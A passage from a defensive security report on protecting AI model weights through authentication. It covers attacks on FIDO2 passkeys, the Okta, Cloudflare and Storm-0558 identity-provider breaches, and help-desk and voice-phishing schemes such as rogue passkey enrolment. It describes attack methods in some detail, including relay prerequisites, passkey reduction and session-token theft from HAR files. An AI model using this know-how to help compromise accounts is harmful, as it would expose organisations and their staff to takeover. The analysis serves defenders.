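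The two companies differed in other ways, so this was not a controlled experiment. Still, it shows that a defence can keep attackers out without preventing employees from being deceived. Some Cloudflare employees were deceived, but the company's login system held. The attackers did not test the domain check, however. After the password, their fake page asked for a code from an app, which was useless at Cloudflare. The campaign therefore shows only how a key requirement performed against attackers who had prepared for codes.

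### Attacks on FIDO2, and ways around it

Researchers have since looked for attacks that do account for FIDO2. In *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) reviewed the known attacks and carried out two themselves. They assumed the cryptography is sound and focused on the user's device and surroundings.

In the first experiment, the researchers altered KeePassXC, a password manager that can store passkeys, so that it always registered a key pair the attacker already had, and they installed it on the victim's computer. Once the victim had registered a passkey for a Google account, the attacker could log in to the account from elsewhere. The attack requires malware on the computer before registration, and it works only on authenticators that generate keys in software on that computer. A company that accepted only attested security keys would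 have refused the registration.

The second experiment was a true relay, aimed at a test account on the work-planning service Linear. The attacker needed all of the following:

- earlier access to the victim's computer, to make its browser trust certificates that the attacker had issued;
- a position on the same local network, to redirect traffic for Linear's domain to the attacker's server;
- no stored record on the computer of the site's true network address, which the attacker ensured by clearing it;
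- a victim who then chose to log in with a passkey.

With these in place, the browser treated the fake site as if it were at Linear's real address. It passed on the genuine challenge, the victim approved, and the attacker used the signature to log in as the victim. The experiment reproduces the weakness of name binding that NIST describes, except that the attacker tampered with the victim's browser instead of deceiving a certificate authority. Channel binding should stop this relay, but the gain would be modest because an attacker who already controls the laptop has easier options, such as copying the session token after a normal login.

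Another attack in the review needs no malware. It targets logins in which a computer displays a QR code, the user scans it with a phone that holds the passkey, and the two devices confirm over Bluetooth that they are close together. The attacker shows the victim a QR code from the attacker's own login attempt and needs equipment within Bluetooth range of the victim's phone. This requirement rules out mass phishing from abroad, but the attack is feasible against a chosen employee in a café or at a conference.

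Berladskyy and Aßmuth conclude that passkeys largely resist phishing as claimed. They found no way to exploit FIDO2 itself remotely without first compromising the victim's device. The difficulty ratings are their own judgement. They performed the relay by hand, and a well-funded group could make it considerably smoother by automating it, but would still need to compromise the laptop first.

The attack that Berladskyy and Aßmuth rate as easy is passkey reduction, which bypasses FIDO2 instead of breaking it. Many sites that offer passkeys still accept passwords, so a fake page can hide the passkey option, or show an error when the victim selects it, and ask for the password instead. If the real site also accepts a texted code, the attacker can relay both the password and the code to log in, even if the victim has a working security key.

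An account therefore resists phishing only if it rejects every login method that can be phished. Giving an employee a security key changes little if the login page still has a link to sign in with a phishable method. An attacker who gets in may also be able to register their own passkey, which would keep working after the victim changes the password.

Companies keep these fallbacks because people get locked out. In the 2018 data, Google users with two-factor login completed only 67% of the challenges that asked for a security key. Nearly everyone who tried to use the key succeeded, so most failures were people who gave up or chose another method, perhaps because they didn't have the key with them. Google's system did not let someone who failed a challenge move to a weaker class of challenge, and Doerfler and colleagues acknowledged that this would lock out some legitimate users. A company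 can refuse weaker fallbacks with less risk of lockouts if each employee has a second key.

### Reliance on signature algorithms

FIDO2 is secure only if nobody can work out a private key from its public key. If someone could do this for one of the algorithms in use, an attacker who obtained an employee's public key could sign challenges without the employee's device. Neither the domain check nor the hardware would prevent this, because the attacker would be sending valid signatures to the real site.

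On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so the public does not know whether the weaknesses affect any that FIDO2 uses. They said the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

WebAuthn can support post-quantum signatures without a redesign. At registration, the site lists the algorithms it accepts in order of preference, and the authenticator uses the first one it supports. The sample code in W3C's draft lists two algorithms based on elliptic curves and one based on RSA, none of which is post-quantum.

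Bindel, Cremers and Zhao proved in 2022 that FIDO2 can be secure against quantum computers, under certain conditions and with minor extensions to the protocol. In 2023 Google released open-source software for a security key that combines an elliptic-curve signature with Dilithium, the basis for one of the US post-quantum standards, so that a forger would have to break both.

An existing passkey cannot switch algorithms, because its key pair works only with the algorithm it was created for. To move to post-quantum signatures, employees would have to register new credentials, and any security key that cannot run the new algorithm would need replacing.

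## Single sign-on and the Okta compromises of 2022 and 2023

With single sign-on, a company can require security keys for all its applications by requiring them at one login page. The applications rely on the identity provider's signed statement and never check the key, so an attacker who can obtain or forge one does not need anyone's security key.

### One login, step by step

Suppose a researcher at the lab opens an internal application for tracking experiments. The steps below follow the OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0*, a standard that many applications use for single sign-on.

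1. The application finds no session token in the browser's request, so it redirects the browser to the identity provider. The redirect includes the application's identifier, a return address and a random number called a nonce.
2. The identity provider authenticates the researcher, ideally with a security key. If the researcher has already logged in that day, the browser sends the provider's own session token and the provider may skip the key.
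3. The provider writes its assertion, which this standard calls an ID token, and signs it with a private key.
4. The provider sends the browser to the return address with a single-use code. The application exchanges the code for the ID token over a direct connection to the provider.
5. The application checks the signature with the provider's public key, then checks the contents of the token.
6. The application issues its own session token and does not normally consult the provider again until that session ends.

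Connect2id, a maker of identity software, compares the ID token to an identity card. Its main parts are as follows.

| Part of the ID token | Contents | What the application's check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The provider that made the token | Logins from a provider the application does not trust |
| Subject | The user | Opening the wrong person's account |
| Audience | The application the token is for | Reuse of a token made for another application |
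| Nonce | The random number from step 1 | Reuse of a token from an earlier login |
| Expiry time | When the token stops being valid | Use of an old token |
| Signature | Made with the provider's private key | Altered or invented tokens |

The token can also include when the researcher authenticated and how strong the method was. An application that protects something valuable can therefore require a security key login within the last few minutes, although it still depends on the provider for that information.

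### What single sign-on gains and what it concentrates

Single sign-on lets an administrator require security keys everywhere at once and block a departing employee's new logins by disabling one account, though sessions already open may last until they expire. The security team can also read one log of logins instead of collecting dozens in different formats. Accounts that still accept a separate password get none of these benefits, and in 2024 attackers used stolen passwords to log in to such accounts at Snowflake's customers.

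Single sign-on concentrates power in the identity provider. A stolen session token for the provider may open every application that relies on it, rather than just one. The provider's administrators can create users, reset their authentication factors and make the system trust logins from a second provider. If an outside company runs the service, its support staff may have some of these powers too. Anyone who holds the private signing key can create an ID token for any user. This concentration also makes the provider's login page worth copying, and attackers built fake Okta login pages in 2026.

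### January 2022: a support engineer's workstation

Okta is an American company that runs the identity provider for thousands of organisations. In January 2022, some of its customer support engineers worked for a contractor, Sitel. Sitel had bought Okta's earlier contractor, Sykes, in September 2021.

According to Okta's (2022) timeline, its security team received an alert at 23:18 UTC on 20 January that someone in a new location had added a password to a Sitel engineer's Okta account. The engineer did not accept the MFA prompt that followed, so the intruder could not log in. Within seventy minutes of the alert, Okta had ended the engineer's sessions and suspended the account.

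Intruders from Lapsus$ had access to Sitel's systems from 16 to 21 January. They took control of a support engineer's workstation through Remote Desktop Protocol, which lets someone operate a Windows computer from elsewhere. The workstation was already logged in to Okta, so they didn't have to pass an MFA check. Okta compared this to a stranger sitting down at a computer left unattended in a coffee shop.

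Support engineers did most of their work in an internal tool called SuperUser, which they used for basic management of customers' tenants. A tenant is the part of Okta's service that holds one customer's users and settings. According to Okta's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the January 2022 Compromise* (2022), the engineers could see lists of users and trigger resets of passwords and MFA, but they couldn't choose the new passwords, create or delete users, or download customer databases. To exploit a reset, an attacker would also have needed access to the user's email account. Lapsus$ might have gained that access for a chosen victim, because it had experience hijacking the phone numbers people use to recover accounts.

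Okta's customers did not hear about the intrusion for two months. Okta sent Sitel technical evidence on 21 January, and a forensic firm hired by Sitel investigated until 28 February. Okta received a summary on 17 March and said it should have reacted faster. On 22 March, 61 days after the first alert, Lapsus$ published screenshots from the workstation. Okta received the full forensic report about nine hours later. In one of its first statements, Okta (2022) described an unsuccessful attempt to compromise an engineer's account, which was true of the login on 20 January but left out the workstation. Okta later acknowledged that it had made a mistake and should have pressed Sitel harder for information.

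Okta first said that as many as 366 customers, about 2.5% of its total, might have been affected, and later reduced the number to two. The first figure was an upper limit that counted every customer whose tenant any Sitel employee had opened in SuperUser during the five days the attackers were inside Sitel, so it included all of Sitel's ordinary support work.

Okta (2022) closed its investigation in April, after a second forensic firm had established that the attackers controlled one workstation for 25 consecutive minutes on 21 January. In that time they opened two customers' tenants in SuperUser and viewed limited information in other applications, such as Slack. They did not manage to reset a password, change a setting or log in to any Okta account directly. Okta's published reports do not give the time of day, so it is unclear whether suspending the engineer's account ended the attackers'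 control.

Cloudflare, an Okta customer, said its security keys had stopped this attack. The keys would have made a password reset much less useful to the attackers, but Okta's findings suggest that the attackers never got far enough to test them.

Okta ended its relationship with Sitel, reduced what support engineers could see in customers' tenants, and took over management of all outside support staff's devices. Okta (2022) announced in October 2022 that these changes were complete.

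### Autumn 2023: session tokens in the support system

The next intruder used the username and password of a service account. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) reports that an Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on an Okta laptop, and that the credentials had been saved to that profile. Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, thought the attacker had most likely obtained them by compromising the employee's personal Google account or a personal device.

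The service account could view and update Okta's customer support cases. Ordinary MFA does not work for service accounts, but KrebsOnSecurity (2023) quotes an Ars Technica journalist who argued that Okta should have limited the network addresses the account could log in from and regularly replaced its credentials.

*Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* (Bradbury, 2023) pointed out that the support system was separate from the service that handles customers' logins. But some of the files in the support system could give an attacker access to that service. To diagnose a fault, a support agent may ask a customer's administrator for a HAR (HTTP archive) file, which records everything the browser and a website send each other. If the administrator is logged in during the recording, the file can include their session token. Anyone who copies the token into another browser can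 continue the administrator's session.

Between 28 September and 17 October 2023, the attacker accessed files belonging to 134 customers, less than 1% of Okta's total, and used tokens from those files to hijack the sessions of five customers. 1Password, BeyondTrust and Cloudflare, which all sell security products, published their own reports of the incident.

BeyondTrust (2023) shows most clearly how little a strong login helped. A BeyondTrust administrator who had logged in with FIDO2 uploaded a HAR file on 2 October at the request of an Okta support agent. Within 30 minutes, an attacker with an IP address in Malaysia was using the session token from that file to act as the administrator. BeyondTrust allowed only company-managed devices to open Okta's administration console, which blocked the attacker there. The attacker then used Okta's API, which accepted the same token without applying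 that rule, to create an account named svc_network_backup that resembled the company's real service accounts. BeyondTrust's monitoring detected the account, and staff disabled it before the attacker could use it.

1Password had noticed an intruder three days earlier, on 29 September. According to its internal *Security Incident report* (2023), an IT employee received an email about a list of administrators that they hadn't requested. The attacker had requested the list, and had altered and activated a connection that let a Google account system authenticate 1Password's users. With a working connection of this kind, an attacker could log in as employees even after the stolen session ended. 1Password removed the connection, and when the attacker tried to use it on 2 October, the login failed. Canahuati (2023) reported in *Okta Support System incident and 1Password* that the attacker had not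 accessed any user data.

Both companies told Okta about the intrusions, but Okta did not find the cause until 16 October. Its investigators looked for people who had opened files from within a support case, but the attacker had downloaded them from a separate Files tab, which produced a different kind of log entry. 1Password missed the download for the same reason. Its investigators confirmed that downloading a file from a case left a record, found no such record from before the attack, and concluded that malware on the employee's laptop was the most likely explanation.

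By 3 October, BeyondTrust suspected that Okta's support system had been compromised, and it kept raising the issue with Okta. On 13 October it gave Okta a network address that the attacker had used. Okta searched its logs for that address, found the service account and disabled it on 17 October. It also revoked the session tokens in the files that it knew the attacker had taken.

Okta's list of files was incomplete, however, because the logs for the attacker's last hours arrived late. On 18 October, Cloudflare's security team found an attacker using an administrator's session token from a support ticket. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) say in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that the team detected this more than 24 hours before Okta notified the company. They also say that the attacker still had access to Okta's support system on 18 October, a day after Okta disabled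 the account. The most likely explanation is that Cloudflare's token was in one of the files Okta had missed. Okta did not revoke the tokens in those files until 19 October. Four of the five customers with hijacked sessions noticed the attack themselves, and Okta alerted the other.

Okta first said the breach affected a "very small number" of customers, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2023), and then put the number at 134. On 29 November it said the attacker had also taken the names and email addresses of everyone who used the support system, except users in two US government environments with a separate system. Axios' *Okta says nearly all customers affected in October breach, not 1%* (2023) reported that the original investigation had missed some of the attacker's actions.

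The attacker obtained files that might contain live session tokens for 134 customers, and contact details for the other customers. Many of those contacts were Okta administrators, which made the list useful for phishing. TechTarget's *Okta* quotes the company as saying that 94% of its customers required MFA for administrators, so about 6% did not.

### Four credentials that Cloudflare did not replace

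Cloudflare contained the October attack within its Okta tenant, but the attacker kept credentials stolen through Okta. Cloudflare rotated (replaced and cancelled) all but four of the thousands of credentials involved. It left out one access token and three service accounts because staff wrongly believed they were unused.

Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas report in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that the attacker began testing the stolen credentials on 14 November. The credentials failed on Cloudflare's Okta login and customer dashboard, but one service account gave the attacker access to a cloud environment that was cut off from the main network and held no sensitive data.

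The next day the attacker used the access token to get through Cloudflare's gateway, then used a service account to enter its Atlassian software, which held the company's wiki and bug reports. The service account belonged to a planning application, Smartsheet, and had administrator rights. On 16 November the attacker used those rights to create an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, in case Cloudflare shut down the Smartsheet one. On 22 November they installed a remote control program on the Atlassian server.

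The attacker opened only 202 of 194,100 wiki pages and 36 of about two million bug reports. They searched for words such as "secret" and "token" and read about MFA bypasses, password resets and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. They also viewed 120 source code repositories and gathered 76 for download, most of which dealt with backups, remote access, identity and network management. Cloudflare believes the attacker worked for a state and wanted lasting access to its global network.

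On 23 November, eight days after entering the Atlassian software, the attacker added the Smartsheet account to an administrator group, which triggered an automated alert. Cloudflare disabled the account 35 minutes later and removed the last of the attacker's tools the next day. It found no sign that the attacker had reached customer data, its global network or its AI models. CrowdStrike, a security firm it hired, found nothing that Cloudflare had missed.

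The attacker tried and failed to get into many other systems, which supports Cloudflare's claim that its internal barriers worked. But the mistake that let the attacker in led Cloudflare to replace more than 5,000 credentials, examine 4,893 systems and divert much of its technical staff for over a month. An inventory showing which program used each credential would have prevented most of this work.

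### Forged statements: the Storm-0558 theft

The attackers in the Okta cases used sessions that real users had started. An attacker who has a provider's signing key doesn't need such a session, because they can write the sign-in statements themselves. In May 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began doing this to read email. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes the group as affiliated with the Chinese government. The group entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

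Storm-0558 had a private key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced consumer keys by hand and stopped doing so after the process contributed to a large outage that year. No automatic system took over, and nothing alerted staff to the age of the keys still in use.

A consumer key should not have opened government mailboxes, because Microsoft used different keys for consumer and business accounts. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why it did. In 2018 Microsoft began publishing the public keys for both kinds of account in one place, and in 2022 its mail system started using that combined list. The mail system's developers assumed a standard software library would check whether a key was allowed to sign for business accounts.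 The library checked only that the signature was mathematically valid, and nobody had written the issuer check from the table above.

Microsoft does not know how the group got the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses and announced in September 2023 that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. In March 2024 it corrected this, saying it had found no crash dump that contained the key. The secure environment where the key belonged already required hardware tokens for login and gave employees only temporary access, so strong staff authentication was evidently not enough to keep the key inside.

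Security keys could not have stopped the attack, because the attackers never logged in. But the mail system did record them reading mail. The State Department had written its own alert for unusual programs opening mailboxes, which led its analysts to the intrusion in mid-June. The alert depended on a detailed log that Microsoft then sold only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had.

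The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, and based its advice on measures that at least one large cloud company already used. Providers should replace signing keys automatically, perhaps monthly, and keep them in isolated hardware. Using a separate key for each customer would limit what an attacker could access with a stolen key. Providers can also record every token they issue and reject any that is not in the record. Google does this where possible, and the check would have exposed Storm-0558's tokens because Microsoft had never issued them. It doesn't work for outside applications that rely on the provider, since they cannot consult the provider's database. The board also recommended tying tokens to a particular session or request, so that a copied token is useless elsewhere.

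### One login or many

These incidents seem to support the objection that single sign-on creates a single point of failure. A simple calculation helps compare single sign-on with the alternative, in which each application manages its own logins.

Suppose a company has 50 applications with separately managed logins, and each login has an independent 2% chance of being compromised in a year. The chance that an attacker compromises at least one is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, and the average is one application a year. If the company instead puts all 50 behind a single sign-on provider that also has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, the average is still one application a year, but the attacker gets all 50 in about two years out of 100 and none in the rest.

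If every login is equally likely to be breached, single sign-on makes break-ins rarer and more damaging without changing the average damage. The odds are rarely equal in practice, because a company can put security keys, device checks and constant monitoring on one login but is unlikely to manage that for 50. Separate logins are also less independent than the calculation assumes, because people reuse passwords across them. Cloudflare's experience also suggests that a single login can be better protected than many separate ones, since the stolen credentials failed at its Okta login and the attacker got in through service accounts that staff had overlooked.

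A developer protecting model weights cares mostly about the one system out of the 50 that holds them, so the right measure is the chance of losing that system, not the average. That chance is 2% under either arrangement. Single sign-on reduces the risk to the weights only if the identity provider is harder to break than a login built specially for them. Such a login is practical to build for a single system with few users. It is therefore sensible to use single sign-on for everything and to protect the weights with a further check that the identity provider does not control.

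### When the identity provider guards the weights

A storage system's further check, beyond single sign-on, is easy to get wrong. The system might let anyone in a "weights readers" group open the files, while the identity provider decides who is in the group. An attacker with an administrator's session could then add an account to the group and read the weights with valid permission. A separate key management system would not help if it relied on the same group. To be independent, the storage system needs its own list of permitted accounts, managed by different people, and must require proof that the identity provider cannot issue, such as a certificate from a separate authority or approval from a second person using their own security key.

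1Password responded to its intrusion by reducing the number of its most powerful administrators, shortening their sessions and refusing logins through other identity providers. Okta has since added options to grant administrator rights only for as long as a task needs them and to require fresh MFA before high-impact actions. It can also end a session if the network address changes. A developer should apply its restrictions to the API as well as the console, because BeyondTrust's attacker got around a console restriction by switching to the API.

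A developer can't inspect its provider's support system, so it should assume that outsiders may read whatever it uploads. Administrators can remove session tokens from a HAR file before sending it, and log out afterwards so that any token left in the file stops working. Okta's support engineers can act as a user inside a customer's tenant only if the customer's administrator allows it, and that permission should stay off except during a support case. If the provider announces a breach, the developer should replace every credential that might have leaked and delete any that appear unused.

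A forged token does not appear in the identity provider's login records, so the storage system has to log each time an account opens the weights. Staff can test these logs by reading a harmless file through every route and checking that each attempt appears. Okta could have found the gap in its logs around the Files tab this way. The identity provider's logs can still help detect stolen sessions. BeyondTrust, for example, looks for user activity with no matching login.

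Organizations also have to keep logs long enough to investigate a compromise. Microsoft no longer had the records that might have shown how its signing key got out, and the Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud providers keep records of access to such keys for at least two years after the key expires.

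## Help desks, enrolment and account recovery

Every login system needs a way to give new employees their first key and to replace lost keys. Anyone who can misuse that process gets their own working credential without having to defeat the existing one. An account is therefore no more secure than the weakest process for adding or replacing its login methods.

Okta points out that an attacker who starts a self-service reset can choose from the verification methods on offer, and will always choose the one that is easiest to phish. Until 2025, most of the social engineering Okta saw sought a password and a one-time code, which are useless at a company that accepts only phishing-resistant logins. As more companies adopted such logins, several groups switched to targeting enrolment and recovery.

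### The life of a credential

At each point in a credential's life, the company has to decide something about a person it may not be able to see.

| Event | What the company must establish | Whom an attacker can persuade |
|---|---|---|
| First enrolment | This is the person it hired | Whoever hands out the first credential |
| Adding a second device | The account's owner is adding it | The employee, who lets the attacker into the account or approves the addition |
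| Loss | The owner is the one reporting it | The help desk |
| Reset | The owner is the one asking | The help desk, or an employee who approves a reset that they did not start |
| Removal | Every method left on the account is the owner's | The employee, who takes an unfamiliar entry for their own |

First enrolment is difficult because a new employee has no credential to prove their identity. Many companies send a temporary password or a link, and anyone who intercepts it can enrol before the employee does. Okta's strongest recommended configuration avoids this by registering a physical security key to the account before the employee receives the key.

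Adding a second device should be easier to secure than enrolling the first, because the employee can use the first to approve it. But some services let anyone with a logged-in session add a login method, so an attacker who steals a session that would have expired within hours can use it to gain permanent access.

When a help desk resets an account, the agent usually clears its registered authentication methods and issues a temporary password. The next person to log in with that password sees an ordinary set-up page and enrols a device. If that person is an attacker, they now have a valid password and a valid second factor, and the real employee is locked out.

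### Callers who pose as an employee

In 2023, callers rang the IT service desks of several American companies that used Okta and asked staff to reset all MFA factors for highly privileged users. According to TechRadar's *Okta warns scammers are going after super admin privileges*, the campaign ran from 29 July to 19 August, and the callers already had the users' passwords. Only the second factor kept them out, and the help desk could remove it. Okta's *Cross-Tenant Impersonation* (2023) advised customers to use phishing-resistant methods for enrolment and recovery as well as for login.

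Weeks later, an intrusion forced the casino company MGM Resorts to shut down many of its systems. MGM told investors that the disruption had cost it about $100 million in earnings and that the attackers had taken customers' personal data. It did not say how they got in. The well-known account comes from vx-underground, a group that collects malware. It said that the ransomware gang ALPHV had found an employee on LinkedIn, called the help desk and deceived it in ten minutes. ALPHV claimed to have held the highest administrator rights in MGM's Okta tenant.

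The story is plausible, though the ten-minute detail may well be embellishment. Okta's chief security officer said that MGM was among five customers hit by the same hackers since August. Caesars, another casino company among the five, confirmed in a filing that the attackers had deceived an outside IT support vendor.

Archie Norman, chairman of the British retailer Marks & Spencer, told a parliamentary committee that attackers got into the company's systems on 17 April 2025 by impersonating a real person whose details they had, and that a third party was involved. The company stopped taking online orders for about six weeks and estimated that it lost £300 million in operating profit. Press reports focused on the help desk that Tata Consultancy Services ran for the retailer. Tata said that none of its systems or users had been compromised, which could be true even if a help desk agent reset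 a Marks & Spencer account at a caller's request.

Less ambitious criminals use the same method. *Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications* (Diallo, 2025) describes a group that, from August 2025, rang help desks, posed as employees to request password resets and then enrolled its own authenticators. These included Okta's app, text messages and voice calls. In some cases the group also changed the security questions. It went straight to payroll software to redirect salaries, but the same access would have let it into the employees' email and documents.

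A developer's help desk is exposed in the same way, and researchers are good targets for impersonation. Their names, employers and projects appear on published papers, and conference programmes show when they are likely to be travelling and might need help with a lost phone.

### Callers who pose as IT

An organisation can at least train its help desk to handle a known list of requests. In the other telephone attack, the attacker poses as the help desk and calls an employee, so any employee with a phone is a possible target.

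Okta has tracked one such group, which it calls O-UNC-053, since March 2026. The callers direct an employee to a copy of the company's login page, collect the password, and talk the employee into reading out a code or approving a prompt. They then copy data from the company's online applications and demand money. The Hacker News' *Okta Links ShinyHunters-Associated Vishing Group to New INCEPTION Data Leak Site* (2026) reports that the group's kit is not designed to bypass passkeys or Okta's own phishing-resistant app.

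The callers prepare for each company. Markovic (2026), in *ShinyHunters-linked crew resurfaces on new leak site*, notes that most of the fake pages imitate Okta, but the one for the carmaker Lucid Motors imitated a different login product. The pages' web addresses now pair a company's name with the word "legal". The callers approach targets entirely by phone, so the addresses have no email set up on them and email filters have nothing to catch. The kit redirects visitors it does not recognise as targets to the company's real login page, which makes the fake harder for investigators to find.

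Until September, data stolen from O-UNC-053's targets appeared on the leak site of ShinyHunters, an established extortion gang, one to 28 days after O-UNC-053 registered a domain for the target. Police arrested two alleged ShinyHunters affiliates that month, and the site went offline. On 16 November, a new site called Inception began to list companies for which O-UNC-053 had registered domains six to 19 days earlier. Okta concluded that O-UNC-053 had very likely changed its brand, but did not say that the group runs Inception.

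Reyes (2026) reports in *Inception Extortion Gang Runs Vishing Campaign on SSO* that Inception denies the connection. An extortion gang's denial is weak evidence, but the timing of domains and listings is also circumstantial. The claimed return of ShinyHunters itself on a new site was still unverified on 25 November, according to *ShinyHunters Return Claim Surfaces on New Leak Site* (Ofonagoro, 2026). Unit 42's *Dialing for Data* (2026) attributes the wider run of telephone attacks, which hit healthcare, finance and other sectors, to affiliates of the Com, a loose network of mostly young, English-speaking criminals. The groups use the same method, so the method matters more to defenders than which group is responsible.

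Inception's claims about its victims need similar caution, because the group profits from being believed. Within days it named AMD, Cigna Healthcare, Henry Schein, Paychex, PepsiCo, AutoZone and Lucid Motors. None had confirmed a breach by 25 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Inception Crew Phones Staff Onto Fake ‘Legal’ Okta Logins* (2026). MGM, Caesars and Marks & Spencer, by contrast, announced their intrusions themselves.

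The security firm ReversingLabs also found lookalike domains prepared for dozens of other brands, including OpenAI and Anthropic. This suggests that these criminals consider AI developers worth calling. But a domain costs only a few dollars to register, and its existence is not evidence that anyone at either company took a call or that an attacker got in.

A second group, O-UNC-067, has been active since at least June 2026 and doesn't need a fake page. It looks for companies whose public login page has a "forgot password" link and whose reset process accepts a code or a push approval. The caller starts a reset on the real site while talking to the employee, who approves it. Requiring a security key at login doesn't prevent this, because the attacker uses the reset process instead.

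### Fake requests to set up a passkey

The move to passkeys has given attackers who phone employees and pose as IT staff a more believable pretext. Microsoft made passkeys the default in its Entra login service on 1 September 2026, and Pomaranski notes in *Can passkeys be phished?* that users who relied on texted codes would be prompted to register one at their next MFA check. Employees may therefore be expecting a call about passkeys. Okta reported that one in five of the warnings it sent customers over a recent month concerned phishing domains containing the word "passkey".

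In September, Microsoft (2026) described intrusions since May that began with a call or message to an employee's personal phone. The attacker claimed to be from the help desk, said that a passkey or login setting needed an urgent update, and supplied a link. Using a personal phone helps the attacker because the company's security software is not on it. In many cases, the employee's memory of the call was the investigators' earliest evidence, and sometimes their only evidence.

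Microsoft found that attackers often used passkey enrolment as a pretext. The enrolment page usually led to an ordinary relay attack. In other cases it led to device code phishing, which abuses a login method for equipment without a convenient keyboard, such as a meeting-room screen. The device shows a short code, and the user logs it in by typing the code into the genuine Microsoft page on another device. In these attacks the code came from the attacker's program, so victims who entered it authorised that program. A passkey doesn't protect against this because the site's address is genuine. Microsoft recommends blocking this login method except where the business needs it.

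Once in, the attackers moved quickly. In one timeline, they passed the MFA check after one minute, opened the account's security settings after four and began requesting access to document sites after 11. They then added their own login method, typically a phone number or an authenticator app. A log entry published by Microsoft shows a new authenticator app on an account less than three minutes after the victim last used theirs. In another case, the attacker had apparently registered an app days earlier and returned to use it.

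Okta had described a more elaborate version in July. Bordjiba (2026), in *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment*, analysed a kit whose operator chooses which page the victim sees next while an accomplice talks to them. After the victim has given up a password and an MFA approval, the kit can show a fake passkey set-up, complete with a "recovery key" of random words to write down and confirm. The fake set-up registers nothing, but Bordjiba thinks it keeps the victim busy while the attacker enrols a real passkey on the account. When Microsoft then emails the victim about a new passkey, the victim believes it is the one they just made.

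Okta inferred the hidden enrolment from the kit's code and had not directly observed a compromised Microsoft account when Bordjiba wrote. But Obsidian Security, which sells monitoring for online applications, investigated two 2026 intrusions with similar enrolments. In both, the intruder enrolled an emulated Android phone in Okta's login app. The device was named "Passkey" in the second intrusion and apparently also in the first. Few employees would question that name in a list of their own devices.

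### iAuthFlow V2 and the passkey that outlasts a reset

In August 2026, the security company Abnormal AI published an analysis of iAuthFlow V2, a phishing kit that automates this last step for Google accounts. The base package costs around $10,000, according to *The passkey the attacker added to your account* (Heaton, 2026).

1. The victim logs in through a fake page that relays each step to Google.
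2. Instead of the inbox, the victim sees a short "processing" message.
3. Behind that message, the kit uses the new session to open the account's passkey settings and enrol a passkey that the attacker holds. In the seller's demonstration this took six seconds from login.
4. The victim later changes the password. The attacker chooses "Try another way" at the login page, uses the passkey and is back in the mailbox.

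An authenticator app added by an attacker is less durable than a passkey because it is only a second factor. Microsoft notes that the app does not by itself preserve access after a complete reset of passwords and sessions. A passkey can replace the password altogether, and Zimmermann points out in *iAuthFlow v2 Adds a Rogue Google Passkey That Survives Reset* that ending all sessions does not remove it. Someone has to delete it from the list of login methods.

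The seller staged the demonstration, Abnormal AI did not reproduce it, and nobody has published a count of victims. Still, the result is what one would expect from how passkeys work. The idea is not new, as Red Hot Cyber's *PoisonSeed* mentions an earlier incident, reported by the security firm Expel, in which an attacker registered a FIDO key after compromising a victim.

Neither the calls that Microsoft described nor the iAuthFlow kit breaks FIDO2. iAuthFlow needs the victim to complete a phishable login, and then it registers a new key pair in the normal way. FIDO2 guarantees that a login comes from a key enrolled on the account, but the service has to make sure that the right person enrolled it.

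### Checking who is calling

Neither employees nor help desks can rely on caller ID to verify who is calling. In an incident that the security firm Bridewell investigated, an employee's personal phone displayed an ordinary New York number when someone claiming to be from IT called. The usual remedy is to hang up and call back. Employees should use the IT number in the company directory, and help desks should use the employee's number held by the human resources department, as the security company Deepwatch recommends.

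Calling the employee back on the number on file takes little effort and stops a caller who knows only the employee's birthday and job title. It fails if the attacker has hijacked the number with a SIM swap or changed it in the HR system. The payroll thieves whom Diallo describes were already inside such systems, so a help desk should not rely on a number that changed recently. Employees also often call the help desk because they have lost their phone, and then they can't answer the call back.

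Deepwatch also suggests checking faces on a video call, but this has become less reliable now that convincing fakes are easy to make. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, transferred about $25 million after a video meeting in which the other participants, including the apparent finance chief, were deepfakes. A help desk agent is easier to fool than a colleague, because the agent has probably never met the employee and has only a badge photograph for comparison.

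Okta can connect to services that examine a government identity document and run a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. These checks are harder to defeat than a help desk agent's judgement, but an attacker can still try to feed the liveness check a deepfake video. Meeting the employee in person removes that risk, but employees who work far from an office may lose a day or more of work.

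Requiring a manager's approval brings in someone who knows the employee and can ask about things that aren't on LinkedIn. This works only if the manager speaks to the employee. Microsoft found attackers using compromised accounts to send messages about passkeys to colleagues over Teams, its chat service, so a typed approval from the manager's account is weak evidence that the manager approved the request. The manager should approve with their own security key, after a conversation that the manager started.

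### Making persuasion useless

All of these checks depend on someone noticing a lie under pressure. It is safer if the help desk agent has nothing useful to give an attacker.

The most effective rule is to require a phishing-resistant method already on the account before anyone can add or change a login method. A stolen session alone then cannot enrol a passkey, so iAuthFlow's last step fails. Microsoft also recommends this rule, and recommends requiring a fresh login and a company-managed device for every such change. The rule is weakest for employees who have no key yet. Okta suggests letting new staff use weaker proof for their first few days, only from a trusted network, and ending the policy with a rule that refuses everything else. Issuing a pre-registered key on the first day is better because it avoids this exception, and the extra work is trivial for people with access to the weights.

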